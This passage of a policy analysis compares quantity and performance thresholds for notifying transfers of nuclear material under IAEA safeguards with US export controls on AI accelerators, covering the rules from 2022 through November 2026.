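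Paragraph 94 covers material that is going somewhere without IAEA safeguards, such as an unsafeguarded plant in a country that already has nuclear weapons. The exporting state must arrange for the recipient state to confirm the transfer to the Agency within three months of accepting responsibility for the material. The Agency normally stops applying safeguards in the exporting country at the handover, so without this confirmation it would have only the exporter's word that the material arrived.

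Paragraph 95 sets the same limit for imports and applies the three-month rule to shipments from the same state. The notice must include the planned date of unpacking, and paragraph 96 forbids the Agency to delay the unpacking. Paragraph 97 requires a special report if an unusual incident, including a significant delay in transit, leads a state to believe that material may have been lost. That paragraph does not mention the effective kilogram, so a shipment too small for advance notice may still need a report if it goes missing.

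Uranium at an earlier stage of processing has a stricter rule on quantity, with no minimum. Paragraph 34 covers uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, such as the yellowcake that mines produce. A state must inform the Agency of every import, and of every export to a state without nuclear weapons, unless the material is for specifically non-nuclear purposes. A state therefore has to report 100 kilograms of yellowcake but need not give advance notice of 9 tonnes of purified natural uranium, which is closer to being useful in a weapon. This is probably because the purified uranium is already in the state's accounts, where smaller transfers show up later, and the yellowcake is not. Paragraph 34 also sets no lead time, so the report can come after the shipment.

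### The American rule and the voluntary notices

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, all members except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on their nuclear material. INFCIRC/153 is the model for their safeguards agreements. The five nuclear-weapon states have given notice of transfers under terms they set themselves.

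When an American company expects its shipments to one country to exceed the limit within 90 days, it must notify the NRC of each one. A single notice therefore cannot cover a series, and the authorities get a date and place for every shipment. Because the duty depends on what the company expects, a company that honestly expects only one small shipment may send it without notice, even if a second order follows a week later.

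The export rule applies only to shipments sent "directly or indirectly" to non-nuclear-weapon states under the treaty. If an American company sends uranium to France for processing and then on to Japan, the company must give notice, because Japan is the final destination. A shipment that stays in France needs no notice under this rule, however large. INFCIRC/153 makes no such exception for the states that follow it. For imports into the United States, notice is required only for material that was under IAEA safeguards in the country it came from.

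eCFR's *Timing of advance notification* sets the American lead times at 20 days before a facility prepares an export and 12 days before it unpacks an import. The export period is six days longer than the two weeks in INFCIRC/153, which gives officials time to pass the notice to Vienna, much as the 45-day period for Schedule 1 chemicals leaves a margin for the OPCW. The details go somewhat beyond the international list. According to eCFR's *Content of advance notification*, the company must give the weight of each element, the chemical composition and physical form, and the approximate number of items, as well as a place where someone can check the quantity.

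The other nuclear-weapon states made their offers by letter. IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material* records that the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States wrote in July 1974, France in February 1984 and China in November 1991. In its letter, which IAEA (1991) circulated under the same title, China promised to give notice of exports above one effective kilogram to countries without nuclear weapons, normally at least ten days ahead. It would then confirm the actual quantity and date of each export soon after the material left. It offered information on imports only after the material arrived.

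China's letter has no clause on successive shipments. Read literally, it would allow any number of exports of 0.9 effective kilograms to the same country in the same month without notice. The omission may be an oversight, or China may not have wanted to commit to adding up sales by different companies. Either way, the letter's limit of one effective kilogram is weaker than the same limit in INFCIRC/153.

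### Limits that serve other purposes

The Additional Protocol and the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines also limit quantities of nuclear material, but neither requires advance notice to the IAEA. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement, gives the Agency more information and access than INFCIRC/153 does. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a group of exporting countries that coordinate the conditions on which they sell nuclear goods.

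The Additional Protocol covers exports that paragraph 34 exempts because they are for non-nuclear uses, such as alloys and ceramics. A state must report a uranium export for these uses if it exceeds 10 tonnes, or if smaller exports to the same country total more than 10 tonnes in the year. The threshold for thorium is 20 tonnes. At the conversion rates for natural uranium and thorium, both thresholds equal exactly one effective kilogram. The report covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 May, so the Agency may learn of a shipment up to 16 months after it left.

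The rule for imports is slightly different, because the importing state adds up what it receives from all countries. Suppose two countries each sell 6 tonnes to a ceramics maker in a third. Neither exporter has to report the sale, but the importing state does, since it has received 12 tonnes. The Agency gets a report only from the importer, so it cannot compare the two sides' figures, as the OPCW can with Schedule 1 chemicals. It does learn the total the importing state received, which matters for what that state could do with the material.

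The Suppliers Group sets much lower limits. Under the 1992 version of its guidelines, in IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1992), the group's conditions do not apply to exports to one country that stay below these totals over 12 months:

- 50 effective grams of plutonium or enriched uranium
- 500 kilograms of natural uranium
- 1,000 kilograms of depleted uranium
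- 1,000 kilograms of thorium

These look like four unrelated amounts, but the conversion factors show that they are one. Five hundred kilograms of natural uranium times 0.0001 is 0.05 effective kilograms, or 50 effective grams, and so is 1,000 kilograms of depleted uranium or thorium times 0.00005. The suppliers took the IAEA's scale and set the line at a twentieth of the IAEA's amount. (The group has revised its guidelines since, including in the version that IAEA (2000) published.)

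Above the threshold, a supplier government should authorise an export only if the recipient government formally promises not to use it for a nuclear explosive and IAEA safeguards cover it. The guidelines also require physical protection against theft, and the same assurances from any later recipient. The next table compares the limits.

| Rule | What happens above the limit | Natural uranium | Uranium at 4% | Plutonium |
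|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/153, transfers | Advance notice to the IAEA | 10 tonnes | 625 kg | 1 kg |
| INFCIRC/153, exemptions | The excess stays under safeguards | 10 tonnes | 125 kg | 1 kg |
| Additional Protocol, non-nuclear exports | Yearly report to the IAEA | 10 tonnes | Not covered | Not covered |
| Suppliers Group, 1992 | Conditions on permission to export | 500 kg | 31 kg | 50 g |

The suppliers' conditions start at an amount 20 times smaller than the duty to notify does, and their longer counting period of 12 months makes them stricter still. At first sight, one would expect them to start at a larger amount, because conditions that can stop a sale burden an exporter more than a duty to notify.

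I think two differences explain most of this.

A government's promise about peaceful use can cover many later shipments, so asking for it adds little work per sale, whereas each notice to the IAEA may lead to an inspector's visit. Material below the IAEA's limit is still under safeguards, but material below the suppliers' limit can go abroad without any of the group's conditions, so a low limit is more important for the suppliers.

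The 1992 guidelines also exempted natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium if the exporting government was satisfied that the buyer would use them only in non-nuclear products. Exporters later narrowed a similar exception in a parallel set of export rules. In October 1993, according to the IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1994), 23 governments wrote that they would export such material under safeguards if the total over 12 months exceeded a set amount and the buyer could still practicably recover the uranium or thorium. They expected the receiving state to arrange for safeguards to end once the material went into an alloy or ceramic. The stated use no longer exempted a large shipment, because the buyer could change its mind before the material reached its final form.

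## Thresholds by performance of a single chip

A per-chip threshold determines which accelerators a rule covers, much as the CWC's schedules do for chemicals. It does not limit how many can be transferred. An exporter needs a licence to ship even one chip of a model above the threshold, but can ship ten thousand of a model below it without one. The United States has controlled AI chips mainly in this way since October 2022.

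A chip company can often change the one specification that a rule measures and leave the rest of the chip alone. A chemist cannot do this with sarin, because any change that took it off Schedule 1 would make it a different compound. New compounds outside the listed families could still serve the same purpose, as the Novichoks could until they were added to Schedule 1 in 2020.

### The 2022 test and the A800 and H800

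BIS first put AI chips on the US control list on 7 October 2022. A data-centre chip needed a licence for China if its speed multiplied by its bit length was 4,800 or more and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The first figure is calculated in the same way as the later TPP. Link speed matters because developers train large models on many chips at once, and these chips constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020, met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

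A chip had to meet both conditions to be controlled, so falling short of either one was enough to exempt it. In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, a version of the A100 for Chinese customers, with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it did the same to the H100 and sold the result as the H800. Both chips kept their full speed in the calculations that AI models need most.

The next table gives the scores of these chips and the later H20, from Nvidia's published specifications. The last two columns show whether the chip list required a licence for China under the 2022 test and its 2023 replacement.

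| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP per mm² of chip | Licence, 2022 test | Licence, 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The slower links did hamper buyers somewhat. The Chinese company DeepSeek said in a December 2024 technical report that it had trained its V3 language model on 2,048 H800s, using software that hid much of the delay in moving data between chips. Other developers may have managed less well. Still, the link condition was a weak barrier, since DeepSeek trained a leading model on chips that Nvidia had built to pass the test.

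### Performance density

In October 2023, BIS dropped link speed from the test and kept the 4,800 threshold for arithmetic speed, so the A800 and H800 now needed a licence. BIS also simplified the entry's calculations, according to the Federal Register, after companies complained that small exporters could not tell whether they were complying.

A company could have evaded a limit on TPP alone by selling several small, efficient chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, in place of one large one. BIS therefore added performance density, which is the chip's TPP divided by the area of its processor silicon in square millimetres. The area includes only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older transistors.

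A chip with a TPP of 2,000 needs a licence if it has 300 square millimetres of silicon, which gives it a density of 6.7. With 800 square millimetres its density is 2.5, and the rule does not cover it. The larger chip costs more to make and usually uses more power for the same work, so it is less suitable for a big cluster.

The 2023 rule combined the two measures into bands. For data-centre chips going to China, they work as follows:

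| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter must do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Get a licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Get a licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify BIS first |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify BIS first |
| Anything lower | | Nothing under this entry |

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below the notice band's threshold of 2,400. At that TPP, the notice band still started at a density of 3.2, but the H20's density was 2.9. It used the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but with most of the arithmetic speed removed, so its density was low. A customer could import 100,000 H20s, equal in TPP to about 15,000 H100s, without a licence or a notice, but needed a licence for a single A800.

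Because BIS no longer measured link speed, the H20 could keep the H100's full 900 gigabytes a second. Its memory bandwidth, which matters most for running trained models, was 4,000 gigabytes a second, against 3,350 for the H100. The list had never measured memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia directly that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth, but did not change the published criteria.

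### The January 2026 rule

BIS added memory bandwidth to its published criteria in the January 2026 rule on licences for China and Macau. The rule opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits, according to the Federal Register.

The H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has faster memory. Its TPP is about 15,800 and its bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes a second, each roughly three-quarters of the limit. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Its TPP is less than 1% below the limit of 21,000, so BIS probably chose that limit with the MI325X in mind.

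The rule counts the bandwidth of all memory attached to the chip, inside or outside the package, so a designer cannot exclude memory from the total by moving it onto the circuit board. The applicant must also report link speed, memory capacity and peak power use, but BIS set no limit on these, although link speed was half of the test in 2022.

The exporter must also show that the computing power of that model sent to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what customers in the United States have received for use there, counted from the model's launch to the date of the application. This limits the total quantity, which a per-chip test alone would not do. If US customers have received 600,000 units, for example, up to 300,000 may be sent to China and Macau.

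The cap makes it much harder to repeat the A800. The rule identifies a model by its specifications, so a version with different links or memory would count as a separate product. If Nvidia built a chip only for Chinese customers, it would have no American sales, and the 50% cap would be zero. The company could get around this by also selling the chip in the United States, but it would have to find American buyers for a deliberately weakened product. The rule's summary also limits the easier review to chips already on sale in the United States on 15 January 2026, although the regulation itself does not repeat that condition.

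Before each shipment of these chips leaves, BIS requires an independent American laboratory to confirm the specifications in the application, rather than relying on the maker's data sheet. The laboratory may test a sample of each batch instead of every chip, and it cannot have a financial stake in any party to the sale. The exporter must also explain any change in the specifications since launch. Under any per-chip threshold, whether the rule applies depends on a technical claim that customs officers cannot check by looking at the goods. Laboratory testing addresses that problem, but the procedure would be too burdensome for a notification.

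### Notice in place of a licence

Chips in the two notice bands fall under Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), a licence exception that lets the exporter ship after notifying BIS. NAC is the closest equivalent in American law to a notification rule for AI chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) described it as notification for chips "with performance just below the restricted threshold".

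The exception also covers some faster chips that the maker does not design or market for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for games, has a TPP of about 5,300, above the licence threshold. Under the text of the exception, exporters can ship a games card of that speed to China after giving notice, but they need a licence for a data-centre chip with the same score. The need for a licence therefore depends heavily on how the maker describes the product, even though buyers can put games cards in servers.

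The November 2024 version of BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* requires the exporter to have a written purchase order, except for commercial samples, and to notify BIS at least 25 calendar days before shipping. The notice gives the chip's TPP and performance density and includes a data sheet that shows how the maker markets the chip. There is no minimum quantity, so even one chip requires notice, as does one milligram of a Schedule 1 chemical.

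Within the 25 days, BIS may reply that the exporter needs a licence. If it hasn't replied by the last day, its online system either refuses the exception or issues a confirmation number, which the exporter enters in the customs declaration. A NAC notice is therefore partly a request for permission, because the company files it on the licence application form and, unlike an exporter of nuclear material, can't ship if it hears nothing. A government shutdown or a long computer failure pauses the 25-day period.

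NAC has looser rules for repeat orders. One notice covers all shipments of the same item to the same end user, up to the quantity or value the exporter stated. A company that expects to sell 5,000 chips to a customer over two years notifies BIS once, 25 days before the first delivery, and sends the rest as orders arrive, with a purchase order for each. Because the stated figure can be an estimate of future sales, the company has a reason to set it high and avoid a second notice. BIS then knows the most that could go to that customer, but has to check customs declarations to find out how much was shipped.

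INFCIRC/153 uses the total of successive shipments to determine whether the duty to notify begins. Under NAC, that duty begins with the first chip, and the total only determines when the exporter has to notify again. An exporter gains nothing by splitting an order, since a notice has to cover every part of it.

An exporter must give notice of chips going to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. It must also give notice of chips going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those countries, wherever the company takes delivery, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in a third country is covered. BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* confirmed in 2024 that computers containing such chips need notice too.

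A NAC notice can go out of date soon after the chips arrive, because the companion exception, ACA, lets the buyer transfer them to another company inside China without telling BIS, as long as no separate ban applies to the new owner. Unlike a Schedule 1 notice, a NAC notice names only the first recipient, and the chips may have several more owners. ACA also allows exports without notice to another group of countries that the United States watches for national security or missile reasons.

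NAC probably survived the rule that BIS issued in November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That rule amended the part of the regulations that contains NAC and rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the previous administration published in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) names two licence exceptions that BIS removed, Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance, but not NAC. Both came from the Diffusion Rule, and NAC is older. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that BIS restored the earlier licence requirements for the country groups that NAC and ACA serve. Neither law firm explicitly confirms that NAC continues, so an exporter would want to check the amended text before relying on the exception.

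### The computer law of 1998

The United States had already tried requiring advance notice for exports of computers within a performance band. In 1997 it emerged that American companies had sold powerful computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without licences. Congress responded with notice provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, and these provisions took effect in February 1998.

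The act applied to about 50 countries that the regulations called Tier 3, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. It measured computer speed in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. A company that wanted to export a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to one of these countries had to notify the Commerce Department ten days ahead. Commerce passed the notice to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy and the arms control agency, and if any of them objected within the ten days, the company had to apply for a licence. Sales to civilian buyers in these countries already required a licence above 7,000 MTOPS. The notice requirement therefore covered exports below the licence threshold, as NAC did 25 years later, and under both rules an export could be refused.

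The limit quickly became outdated. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as the first personal computer that the US government had classified as a weapon, because it was fast enough to fall under the export rules. The president could raise the limit, but he had to report to Congress and then wait, at first for 180 days. President Clinton announced increases to 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999, 12,500 and then 28,000 in 2000, and 85,000 in January 2001. A year later President Bush announced an increase to 190,000, which was 95 times the original limit of about four years earlier.

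The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor (now called the Government Accountability Office), objected that the executive branch kept raising the limit without adequately analysing what other countries could do with the faster machines. In a December 2000 report, it called the control system ineffective because the limit applied to individual machines, so a buyer could link many computers within the limit into a cluster that outperformed a controlled computer. The report also criticised MTOPS as an outdated measure.

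The clustering objection is stronger for accelerators than it was for office computers in 2000. Makers design accelerators to work in large linked groups, and sell the networking equipment and software to connect them. A buyer who can't get one fast chip can often get several slower ones instead, although the extra links, power and programming cost money.

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations a second. The new measure counts only calculations with numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the result by 0.9 for processors that work on long lists of numbers at once and by 0.3 for others. The weighting was meant to favour ordinary processors and identify those suited to scientific work. The licence exception APP, in BIS's *15 CFR Part 740*, is named after the measure.

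The limit in 2006 was 0.75 weighted teraflops. A single H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 60 weighted teraflops, or 80 times that limit. But AI needs little 64-bit arithmetic, so a company could build an excellent AI accelerator that scores close to zero on the 2006 measure. That is one reason BIS needed a separate entry for AI chips in 2022.

### Fixed and indexed limits

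A performance limit can be fixed, or it can be indexed so that it changes by a formula, for example with the speed of the best chip on sale. All the American limits have been fixed, so officials have had to revise them by hand.

A fixed limit is easy to apply because an exporter compares one number with another and gets the same answer every year. As chips improve, however, it covers more and more ordinary products, and an office that wants notice of unusual shipments receives many notices about normal ones. The MTOPS limit covered a desktop computer within two years, and a new gaming card exceeded the 4,800 limit in the month that BIS published it.

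Indexing would remove much of that work. If the limit were half the TPP of the fastest chip on sale, it would have risen from about 2,500 with the A100 to about 7,900 with the H100, without a new rule. But the A100, with a TPP of 4,992, would then have dropped out of the system as soon as the H100 appeared, although its performance had not changed. This is a serious loss if the authority wants to know where computing power is, because older chips remain useful for years.

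The index also depends on someone supplying data. In a market with one dominant seller, that company would move the limit whenever it launched a product. A formula based on time, such as a doubling every two years, avoids this but may be badly wrong. Starting from 2,000 MTOPS in 1998, it would have given 8,000 in 2002, when the government chose 190,000. Faster processors alone cannot explain the gap. Makers were also putting more processors into each machine, and two administrations wanted looser controls, a change of policy that a formula could not anticipate.

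The January 2026 cap is already indexed, but to American sales rather than speed. Exports can grow with the home market without BIS reconsidering a number each year, but BIS has to trust or verify the applicant's sales records, including whether the chips stayed in the United States. The cap also sets no absolute limit, so if American demand doubles, the amount that may go to China doubles too, regardless of what China could do with the chips.

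An authority's choice between a fixed and an indexed limit depends partly on its aim. If a given amount of computing power is dangerous in itself, a fixed limit fits, because the danger does not shrink when a faster chip comes out. If the aim is to keep a lead over a rival, the limit should rise as the leading chips improve. American policy has mixed the two. The January rule cites technological superiority, which points to an index, but it set fixed numbers.

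How long a limit lasts also depends on whether it triggers a licence or a notice. An out-of-date licence limit stops or delays sales of ordinary goods, so companies press for an increase and usually get one. An out-of-date notice limit need only add paperwork, but the 1998 law attached a ten-day wait and a possible refusal to each notice, and companies pressed for increases too. A fixed notice limit would probably last longer if exporters could ship as soon as they had sent the notice, or if the wait applied only to the newest chips.

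Buyers can time their purchases around a change in the limit if they know the date in advance. BIS refused to delay its October 2022 controls by six months because it expected Chinese buyers to use the time to stockpile chipmaking equipment and parts for supercomputers. If an index raises the limit on a known date, a buyer who wants to avoid notification can instead wait a few months until the chip falls below it. Scheduled reviews, with the new number published on the day it takes effect, would reduce both problems but give exporters no time to prepare.

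An index would not have resolved the auditors' objection about linked machines. With a TPP limit of 4,800, a buyer needs seven chips just below the limit to match two H100s, and with a limit of 7,900 it needs about four, ignoring any performance lost in linking them. Changing the limit changes how many chips the buyer must link, and only a count of the chips would reveal that number.

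## Thresholds by number of chips and by total computing power

A rule can measure a transfer by the number of chips or by their combined TPP. The number of chips is easier to report, since an exporter can count them without a data sheet and a customs officer can check the count by opening the boxes. But two shipments with the same number of chips can differ greatly in computing power.

### A thousand chips

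If a treaty required notice of every transfer of 1,000 or more accelerators, an exporter could send 999 Nvidia B300s without notice but would have to report 1,000 older H100s, which have less than a third of the computing power. The 1,000 H100s have an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of about 15.8 million. A B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, according to the estimate in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), so 999 of them have about 54 million.

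A threshold by number also becomes looser over time, because newer chips are more powerful. A thousand A100s, Nvidia's leading chips in 2020, have a total TPP of 5 million, and a thousand B300s have nearly 11 times that. A fixed TPP threshold becomes tighter, because fewer chips are needed to reach it. The November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million is equivalent to about 2,400 A100s, 760 H100s or 220 B300s. Officials would have to keep lowering a threshold by number to hold the permitted computing power steady, and keep raising a TPP threshold to stop ordinary orders from crossing it.

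### What counts as one unit

A die is a single piece of silicon. Makers put one or more dies in a package with memory, mount the package on a module, and build the modules into servers and racks. Nvidia's H100 usually ships in servers of eight, and the B300 also comes in racks of 72. A rule that says "1,000 units" without defining the unit could mean any of these:

| 1,000 units of | Accelerators | Aggregate TPP |
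|---|---|---|
| H100 modules | 1,000 | 15.8 million |
| B300 modules | 1,000 | 54 million |
| Eight-chip H100 servers | 8,000 | 127 million |
| B300 racks | 72,000 | 3.9 billion |

Chip makers sometimes change what they count as one chip. Each B300 package contains two large dies, and Nvidia calls the package one GPU. In March 2025 Nvidia announced a later rack as the NVL144, counting the dies, but by January 2026 it called the same design the NVL72, counting the packages. Under a rule that used the maker's count, the rack would have gone from 144 units to 72 with no change in the hardware. Aggregate TPP is the same either way, because the TPP of a package already includes both dies.

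An accelerator can also cross several borders before anyone uses it. One country may make the die, another may package it, and a third may build the server. If every transfer counted, one chip would produce three notices and appear in the totals as three chips. This would inflate both the chip count and the total computing power. The simplest solution is to count only what the final owner receives.

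Press reports in March 2026 described a draft US Commerce Department rule that would have required licences for chips worldwide, with conditions that depended on how many chips were bought. Buyers of up to about 1,000 chips would reportedly have faced a simple review. For 200,000 or more, the buyer's country might have had to invest in American AI or give security guarantees. The department withdrew the draft later that month without publishing it.

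A tier of 1,000 chips means little unless the rule specifies the chip model. If the draft's tiers counted chips of one model, with other chips converted to their equivalent in that model, they were totals of computing power.

Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that a narrower rule was being prepared later in the year and called it a cut-down version of the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule BIS issued in November sets its threshold in TPP and has no tiers based on the number of chips.

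### The AI Diffusion Rule's limits

The AI Diffusion Rule imposed a worldwide licence requirement but set several thresholds below which a licence was unnecessary or easier to get. All of them applied to the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP).

The smallest allowance, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), let a single ultimate consignee receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s or 500 B300s. The exception excluded buyers in China and other countries under US arms embargoes, as well as companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those countries.

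Its aggregation rule was stricter than anything in nuclear safeguards. All shipments from all exporters counted towards the buyer's limit, even if they passed through different freight companies on the way. The ultimate consignee was the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so ten subsidiaries of one group shared a single allowance. (A buyer with headquarters in one of America's closest allies could instead count the chips against the limit of another company that would run them.)

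The exception covered only exports made "directly" to the ultimate consignee and did not allow later transfers within a country. This effectively shut out distributors. A dealer in Warsaw, for example, could not import 500 chips under the exception and then look for Polish customers, because each resale would have been a transfer within Poland.

Although the 26.9 million limit decided whether an exporter needed a licence, the exception also required three kinds of message to BIS:

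- Before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, the exporter had to notify BIS.
- Within 30 days after every shipment, the exporter had to send BIS a copy of a certificate signed by the buyer.
- When a buyer had received its full allowance for the year, the buyer itself had to tell BIS.

The first of these was a true transfer notification, with a threshold in aggregate TPP. The text covers a shipment "with an aggregate TPP of 3,200,000", and BIS presumably meant that amount or more. The notification had no waiting period, so an email on the morning of the shipment would have been enough. If a Polish university had bought 150 H100s (2.4 million TPP), BIS would have learned of it within a month from the certificate, whereas it would have been notified of a purchase of 300 (4.8 million TPP) before the chips left.

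The certificate required the buyer to state that it had not already received 26.9 million TPP that year, but not how much it had received. A buyer with 25 million could truthfully sign, and an exporter could then unknowingly take it over the limit by sending another 5 million. The final report came from the buyer, who had the complete figures but also the most to lose by sending it. To apply a limit to the combined shipments of several exporters, someone must be able to see them all. BIS could have added them up from the certificates only if these gave quantities, which was not required.

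Above the low-volume allowance, country caps applied. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), BIS would presume that it should approve licences for many countries until each reached its cap. The cap was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) listed India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates among the affected countries.

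Under a country cap, importers compete for the same allowance of chips. Hughes Hubbard & Reed warned clients that they were now in a race with other importers unless they obtained a special certification from BIS, which would allow one company more than six times the amount otherwise available to its whole country.

According to the White House's summary, low-volume orders did not count against the cap. Thirty companies in one country could therefore each have received 1,700 H100s in a year, 51,000 in total, without using any of the country's cap.

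Other limits were set as a share of a company's chips. A company with the widest certification, for example, had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. A share limit needs no revision when chips get faster, but checking it requires a complete inventory of the company's chips, which no single exporter has.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to protests from industry and American allies. The limits are evidence of how officials thought a total should work, but because the rule was never enforced, nobody knows how many notices the 3.2 million threshold would have produced or how many buyers would have reported reaching their limit.

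### The rule of November 2026

The new rule counts computing power that a data centre supplies to its customers, whereas the Diffusion Rule counted chips that a buyer received. Its licence requirement applies when the exporter knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies, meaning those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. (The text calls the chips "super intelligence" semiconductors, because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".)

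Here is how the threshold compares with those of the Diffusion Rule, with rounded chip numbers:

| Threshold | TPP | H100s | B300s | What it triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, one shipment | 3.2 million | 200 | 60 | Notice to BIS |
| 2025, one buyer in a year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 500 | Licence |
| 2025, one country | 790 million | 50,000 | 14,600 | End of the presumption of approval |
| 2026, access for restricted companies | 12 million | 760 | 220 | Licence |

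The 2026 threshold does not depend on the size of the shipment. If a data centre in Europe already rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, an exporter needs a licence to send it even one more chip. If the data centre has no such customers and expects none, the exporter can send 10,000 chips without a licence under this provision.

The threshold is less precise in practice when operators rent out whole racks. By the National Law Review's figures, four racks of Nvidia's B200, the model before the B300, total about 10.4 million TPP and five total about 13 million, so an operator that rents whole racks to restricted companies can rent out at most four without crossing the threshold.

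The trigger also does not account for how long the chips run, which affects a customer's total computation. A data centre that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company for one week provides 15.8 million TPP and crosses the threshold. One that rents out 700 for a year provides about 11 million and stays below it, although the customer gets 36 times as much computation.

Several parts of the aggregation rule remain unclear, including whether it counts customers separately or together. The law firm Katten refers to access for "a" restricted company, while Morrison Foerster refers to access for restricted companies in the plural. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 5 million TPP, they exceed the threshold when counted together but not when counted separately.

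The text is more specific about "linked data centers". The rule, as quoted in The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), defines them by networks that let facilities share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". Two linked sites that each supply 7 million TPP to the same Chinese company cross the threshold together. If the operator runs the sites independently, they apparently do not, which gives it a reason to keep them separate.

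Chips can also come under the rule after they arrive. If a data centre starts to supply restricted companies above the threshold, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the change as a transfer within the country. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already supplying such companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. INFCIRC/153 has no similar rule for a change of customer, because inspectors keep visiting the material after it arrives.

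The National Law Review describes two layers of diligence, because the exporter must also obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. An exporter of nuclear material only needs to know the weight, enrichment and destination.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exported. A Chinese company can therefore rent more than 12 million TPP in Virginia without triggering this requirement.

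BIS also reads an older control, dating from 2023, to require a licence where a restricted company is the main user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its total computing power. The combined effect depends on the size of the site:

- A site with 200 H100s that rents 120 to a Chinese company provides only 1.9 million TPP, but that is 60% of its capacity, so the older control applies.
- A site with 20,000 H100s that rents out 1,000 provides 15.8 million TPP, or 5% of its capacity, so the new threshold applies.
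- A site with 1,000 H100s that rents out 400 provides 6.3 million TPP, or 40%, and neither applies.

### Reports in place of licences

The November rule also requires a licence for any quantity of advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers chips likely to be diverted to restricted buyers. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a separate exception for approved companies, but the rule's summary lists only the other five countries.

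An exporter needs no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but it must report these shipments monthly. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report lists the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date of the transaction. The report is due by the first business day of the following month.

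Such a report is close to a transfer notification without a threshold, except that it comes after the chips have arrived. A shipment on 30 November must be reported by the next day, but one on 1 December need not be reported until 4 January. Because the report contains both the number of chips and their TPP, BIS can total either one, or recalculate from old reports if it later adopts another measure. An exporter who already has the invoice and the data sheet can supply both figures with almost no extra work.

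A second report replaces a licence when a data centre provides computing power only for a commercial recommender system, the software that shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is and how much aggregate TPP the customer gets. Katten points out that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this, since it lets operators serving recommender systems continue for 90 days but then requires a licence.

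### The objections and BIS's reasons

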